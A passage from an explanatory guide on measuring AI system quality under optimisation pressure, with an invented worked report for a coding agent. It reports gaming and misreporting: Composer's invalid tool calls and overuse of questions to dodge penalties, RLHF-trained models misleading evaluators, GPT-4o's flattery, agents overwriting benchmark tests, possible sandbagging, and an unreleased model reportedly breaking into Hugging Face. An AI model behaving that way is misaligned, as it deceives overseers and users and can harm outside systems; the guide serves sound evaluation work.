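| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
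| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria when grading the untrained model's answers. Someone who validated it then might have considered it good enough. By the end of training, almost two-thirds of the new credit it gave on medical questions was for criteria that the whole panel judged unmet. Often the answer had met only one part of a two-part criterion.

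The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judge models that applied the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judge models that gave an overall verdict without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in the data added points for something the answer should contain, so training rewarded adding claims more than leaving out doubtful ones. These verdicts also came from models, so human review would be a useful check.

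*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates the effect of a flawed grader by using tasks that also have an exact grader. When the exact grader supplied the reward, 150 training steps raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. With the flawed grader, the same amount of training lowered the true score to 0.667, while the flawed grader gave a score of 0.940. Training itself therefore did not cause the decline.

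### When training makes people worse graders

Human reviewers can lose accuracy in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce answers that people are likely to approve.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

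Two reading experiments used different reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written simple tests.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
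|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so the rise in approval did not reflect better work. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. In the programming experiment, evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of an evaluator's tests.

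Later work has cast serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The model under training received only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

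Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena-vote experiment with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or other details as well as the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't read everything either.

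The reading results are weak evidence about well-built training. The programming result is stronger, although the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The reward in the programming experiment was in effect a test suite with low coverage, and many coding systems train against tests that miss some errors. The result shows that training on a weak grader can also make careful people less accurate, but not how often this happens in practice.

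### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A version of this problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the product's main model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered users. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how its model came to flatter users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not estimate how much of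 the flattery came from the ratings.

Most of the evidence before the release was good:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for flattery | None in the release process |

OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers had not specifically reported flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone.

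The trial with users could not have been an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the model then scores better in a trial that counts those ratings. The testers' impressions were less precise but did not share this bias. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

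OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block releases over problems of behaviour even when user trials look good.

### Do people rate flattery higher when it misleads them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that measured both users' ratings and users' judgement. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Half got a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and half got one that did not.

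People who talked to the flattering model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants also rated the flattering model's answers about 9% higher in quality. A developer choosing between the two models by ratings would have chosen the flattering one.

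Nobody could check who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some of the people may have been right to feel vindicated. Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants, reduced this problem by asking participants to imagine being someone whom a large online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Those who read a flattering reply felt 43% to 62% more in the right than those who read a critical one. The experiments measured intentions shortly after one exchange, so they don't establish what people later did.

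*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports the same conclusion for discussions of opinion. Participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. The odds that a discussion would lower someone's confidence were about five times as high with the objective assistant as with an ordinary one. Lower confidence doesn't always mean better judgement, but an assistant that sometimes needs to tell people they may be wrong will get lower ratings for doing so. The ordinary assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the flattering ones.

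People don't always prefer flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on technical problems with two chatbots and rated the less flattering one higher for offering alternative ideas, keeping them engaged and how much they felt they had improved. But few noticed that one chatbot agreed with them more, and some blamed their own questions when the flattering one didn't help. The study is small, but it suggests that ratings may be more trustworthy when users are trying to solve a problem than when they want support in an argument.

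### A coding agent that learned to avoid penalties

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, and releases the new version if it does well on a set of tests.

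Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties, one of which used invalid tool calls. Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures were never counted. Cursor fixed the reward by counting invalid calls as failures.

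The second problem was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid penalties by not writing code. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking too many questions a worse choice than editing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share. The company hasn't published the new formula.

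As with Cursor Tab, which is not penalised for making no suggestion, an agent that attempts only the safer edits can have a larger share of them kept without being any more capable. Cursor reports that an improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These figures are more informative alongside the share of requests that led to an edit.

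Jackson and colleagues argue that live feedback makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain when a model fails to do the job. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less convincing for flattery, because the users it misleads are often satisfied.

### How to check a measure under pressure

1. Keep one measure out of training. Its mistakes should differ from those of the grader that supplies the reward. If training uses quick votes, for example, the separate measure could be a slow review by experts. Developers should also avoid using it repeatedly to choose between versions, because that puts it under pressure too. As with the versions that companies tested privately on Arena, the best result will tend to be too high, so the final version needs a fresh sample.

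2. Plot the separate measure against the optimised score at regular points in training.

| Optimised score | Separate measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The system is improving, perhaps by less than the score suggests |
| Rises | Stays flat | The system is now learning only to please the grader |
| Rises | Falls | Training is doing damage, and an earlier version is better |
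| Stuck near its maximum | Stays flat | The grader passes nearly everything, so training has little to learn from |

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the optimised score of a model trained on medical questions rose to 72%, but its score on a separate measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of its 600 steps. Chance may explain part of this three-point fall, since the peak is the best of many noisy measurements. Chance is much less likely to explain the fall on science questions, where the separate measure went from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4%.

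The plot should also include simple statistics, such as answer length, the number of invalid tool calls and the share of requests that the system answers with a question. These are easy to collect and can reveal a change in behaviour before anyone knows whether it is harmful.

When outside review is too expensive to repeat often, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign. They show the model the grading criteria, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the criteria. That likelihood rises as the model absorbs the criteria. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, both peaked in the middle of training, while the judge's own score was still rising near the end.

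3. Draw new human samples from the highest-scoring outputs. Outputs that exploit the grader's mistakes collect there, and a random sample may contain few of them. Suppose reviewers approve 85% of all outputs that pass but only 60% of the top-scoring twentieth. The highest scores then indicate worse work, and pushing them higher is likely to do harm. These reviewers need more time and better tools than the people whose approval the system learned to win. A random sample is still necessary to estimate the overall rate.

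4. Validate the grader again after each major change to the system, the reward or the people who use it. Old error rates can be badly misleading. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of a newly trained system's outputs and have a sensitivity of 90%. With a specificity of 70%, measured before training, the corrected rate would be 50%. If training has lowered their specificity to 52%, about as much as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the true rate is 29%. Developers should test the complete update as well as its parts, since the changes to GPT-4o looked harmless until OpenAI combined them.

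## Matching the evidence to the decision and reporting it

A company choosing a coding agent loses most from false passes. If the tests pass bad patches, the agent looks more useful than it is, and the company pays for it and then has to repair its work. False fails are the greater risk for a developer checking whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. An output should pass that test if the attack works, so a grader that fails some working attacks makes the model look safer than it is.

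Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that succeeds at 40% or more of a set of hacking tasks. The grader passes only 70% of the successful attacks and none of the failed ones. A model that succeeds at half the tasks therefore scores 35%, so the developer releases it without the safeguards.

The relevant number of attempts also depends on the decision. Attackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so they can keep trying until one does. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Pass@20 is therefore more relevant than pass@1 to this risk, while pass@1 is usually more relevant to a company choosing a coding agent.

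### How OpenAI uses test results to judge danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

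The current text is version 2, from April 2025, but it may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes a framework for its newer practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, still assesses models in the same three areas.

Under version 2, OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and considers how sound the tests are. The group can decide that the model has reached the capability or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.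 OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations.

Several of the rules guard against false fails. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolds. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, the framework calls for either a test method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

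Evaluators have to decide which claim they are testing before they can interpret a refusal. A refusal hides what a model can do, but it is the right response when the question is whether the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of the same model with different safeguards, including a version with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests to help evade screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

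However, the framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to recommend no further action if a model scores below the indicative thresholds. This is a weakness because it makes a deep dive optional in the case where false fails would do the most harm. OpenAI could reduce this risk by regularly choosing some low-scoring models for a deep dive.

The faults in coding benchmarks also matter for safety decisions. OpenAI adapted SWE-bench for use under the framework in 2024, and its later audits found many tests that reject correct solutions. A safety team that relied on such tests would underestimate its model's abilities. OpenAI warned in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

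*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The company was more cautious with its next model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It immediately began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

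Caution also takes money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. If Astra had been harmless, part of this expense and delay would have been the result of a false pass. That seems reasonable for a model that might break into well-protected systems, but a company choosing a tool to fix spelling mistakes would be foolish to accept anything like it.

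### What four common decisions require

The same pass rate may be good enough for one decision and useless for another:

| Decision | Claim needed | Minimum evidence | What rules the rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between systems | A does more of our tasks correctly than B | The same tasks and number of attempts, a human sample from each system, and an interval for the difference | Copied answers, or error rates measured on only one system |
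| Setting the amount of human review | At most a given share of passing outputs are bad | A random sample of passing outputs from our own work, and the cost of a missed fault | Reviewers who approve almost everything |
| Forecasting progress | The true success rate is rising at a given speed | Old and new systems run on the same tasks, with the grader checked on both | Changed tests, leaked solutions, or scores near the maximum |
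| Applying a safety threshold | The model stays below the threshold even when skilled people try to get the most from it | Strong scaffolds, no refusals, repeated attempts, and an upper limit on the success rate | Too many false fails, or signs of deliberate underperformance |

The last row applies to decisions to clear a model. A test with many false fails can't justify clearing it, but a high score on that test may still be a good reason to add safeguards. A small sample can't justify clearing it either, because a model that fails all 30 attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate of almost 12%.

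For the second row, the amount of review depends on what a mistake costs. Reading a passing change is worthwhile when:

share of passes that are bad × share of faults the reviewer catches × cost of a missed fault > cost of the review

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes, the reviewer catches two-thirds of the faults, and a missed fault takes five hours to fix. Review saves time overall if more than 10% of the passing changes are bad. If 30% are bad, each review saves an average of one hour of repair time. If a missed fault takes only half an hour to fix, the same review saves six minutes of repair time and isn't worth doing.

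### A complete report for an invented coding agent

A company wants to know whether Tern, a hypothetical coding agent, can take over small repairs to its billing software. All the numbers in Tern's report are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Maintainers would merge at least 35% of Tern's changes, the level at which it pays for itself |
| Target outcome | The change fixes the bug, breaks nothing, and a maintainer from another team would merge it as it stands |
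| Task audit | Engineers checked 430 recent bug reports and removed 30: 18 with overly strict tests, eight whose tests missed the bug, and four that contained the fix. Tern had no internet access and could not see the project's later history |
| Pass rate | 248 of 400 (62%) with one attempt each. Before the audit, 255 of 430 (59%) |
| Human sample | Without seeing the test results, maintainers would merge 70 of 100 randomly chosen passes and 4 of 50 randomly chosen failures. They would also merge 34 of 40 human-written changes (85%). Two maintainers read 50 of the same changes and agreed on 43 |
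| Corrected rate | 46% (95% interval 40% to 53%) |
| Feature tests | Shortening Tern's long descriptions changed the number of approvals from 23 to 21 out of 40. When engineers planted bugs in 40 good changes, the tests caught 26 and the maintainers 33 |
| Optimisation | The company chose the best of six prompts using 60 other tasks, then ran these 400 once. The vendor has not disclosed what it trained Tern on |
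| Limits | Small bugs in one project. No evidence on security, on larger jobs or on time saved |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027, or as soon as the model, prompt or scaffold changes |

Weighting the results for passes and failures by their shares of the 400 tasks gives the corrected rate:

0.62 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.08 = 0.46

The standard error is 3.5 points, which includes the uncertainty from having only 400 tasks. Even the lower end of the interval is above 35%, so the evidence supports the claim. The results also imply that the tests have a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of about 65%. Using these values in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the same 46%.

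Based on the raw 62%, the company would have made the same purchase but chosen a different way of working. Maintainers would reject 30% of the changes that pass the tests, so at the costs in the earlier example, the company should have someone read every passing change.

The report gives the human baseline but doesn't divide by it, because the company needs to know how many of Tern's changes it would merge. Someone comparing Tern with human programmers would divide 46% by 85% and get 55%.

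The interval doesn't account for bugs that the maintainers miss. They missed seven of the 40 planted bugs, so some of the changes they would merge probably contain bugs. The 46% estimates the share of changes they would merge, and the share without bugs is likely to be lower.

An expiry date is useful even when nobody has changed the tests, because a test can stop working when something it depends on changes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. In the Chrome browser section, 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's measured score by 28 points.

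### Two published standards

Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld as part of a larger project that produced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is for people who build or use tests of AI agents. The first part of the checklist covers whether only agents with the ability being tested can complete the tasks, and the second covers whether the grader recognises success. The third has 13 items on reporting, such as stating what the benchmark measures, estimating how much its known flaws affect the scores, and comparing the results with suitable baselines.

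Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and none met every reporting item. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent without the password could still overwrite each test with one that always passes, and so score 100%.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One type of attack makes a database pause and measures the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command without checking that the command had run, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. This flaw inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 points, which could have needlessly alarmed a safety team.

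Zhu and colleagues' checklist gives a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies. The totals are a poor guide to which benchmark to trust, because a single fault like the one in SWE-Lancer can make all of a benchmark's scores worthless. The checklist is more useful as a list of things to look for.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a shorter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should publish these with it:

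- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the tasks don't mention
- what they did to prevent leaked answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

Ganhotra is concerned with buyers and imagines, for example, an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model without learning that the benchmark's makers no longer trust it.

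The rule also covers companies' private benchmarks, where it would change current practice most. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how anyone had checked it. Even OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro does not meet the rule, as Ganhotra points out, because the company did not publish its verdict on each task.

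Ganhotra's rule is easier for a buyer to use, because checking whether an audit trail exists takes only a few minutes. The checklist is better for someone building a benchmark, because it explains how each type of grader fails. Both are mainly about the benchmark, though, and a buyer also needs evidence about the particular system and the work it will do. Tern's report therefore includes a human sample from the company's own bug reports and a record of how the company chose the prompt.

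The checklist encourages developers to publish their tasks and grading software, but also to protect the benchmark from contamination. One compromise is to publish the full audit for a random part of the benchmark and keep the rest private.

### Whether validation costs too much

Developers can reasonably object that this takes too long. Grading one model on GDPval took about 2,000 hours of experts' time, and a company may replace a model within months. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives its more frequent releases as a reason for relying on automated tests.

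But a small random sample is enough to limit how wrong a pass rate can be. For a 95% interval, the number of outputs that people need to judge is about:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the true share of good outputs. The worst case is p = 50%, where a margin of ten points requires about 96 outputs. At 15 minutes each, that is 24 hours of work. If p is 90%, 35 outputs are enough. A margin of five points requires about 384 outputs in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues also recommend sampling when a developer doesn't have the resources to remove every flaw.

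Suppose a vendor advertises a pass rate of 80%. Without auditing the tests, a buyer's engineers review 96 randomly chosen outputs in three working days and approve 48. The true rate is probably between 40% and 60%, so the advertised figure is too high by at least about 20 points.

A sample of this size is less useful for comparing two systems with similar rates. With 96 outputs from each system, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points.

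The sample of 96 changes is also not much use for detecting rare disasters. If one change in 200 deletes customers' data, there is a 62% chance that none of the 96 will. A company that fears this kind of failure has to search for it directly, for example by giving the agent tasks where a careless change would delete data.
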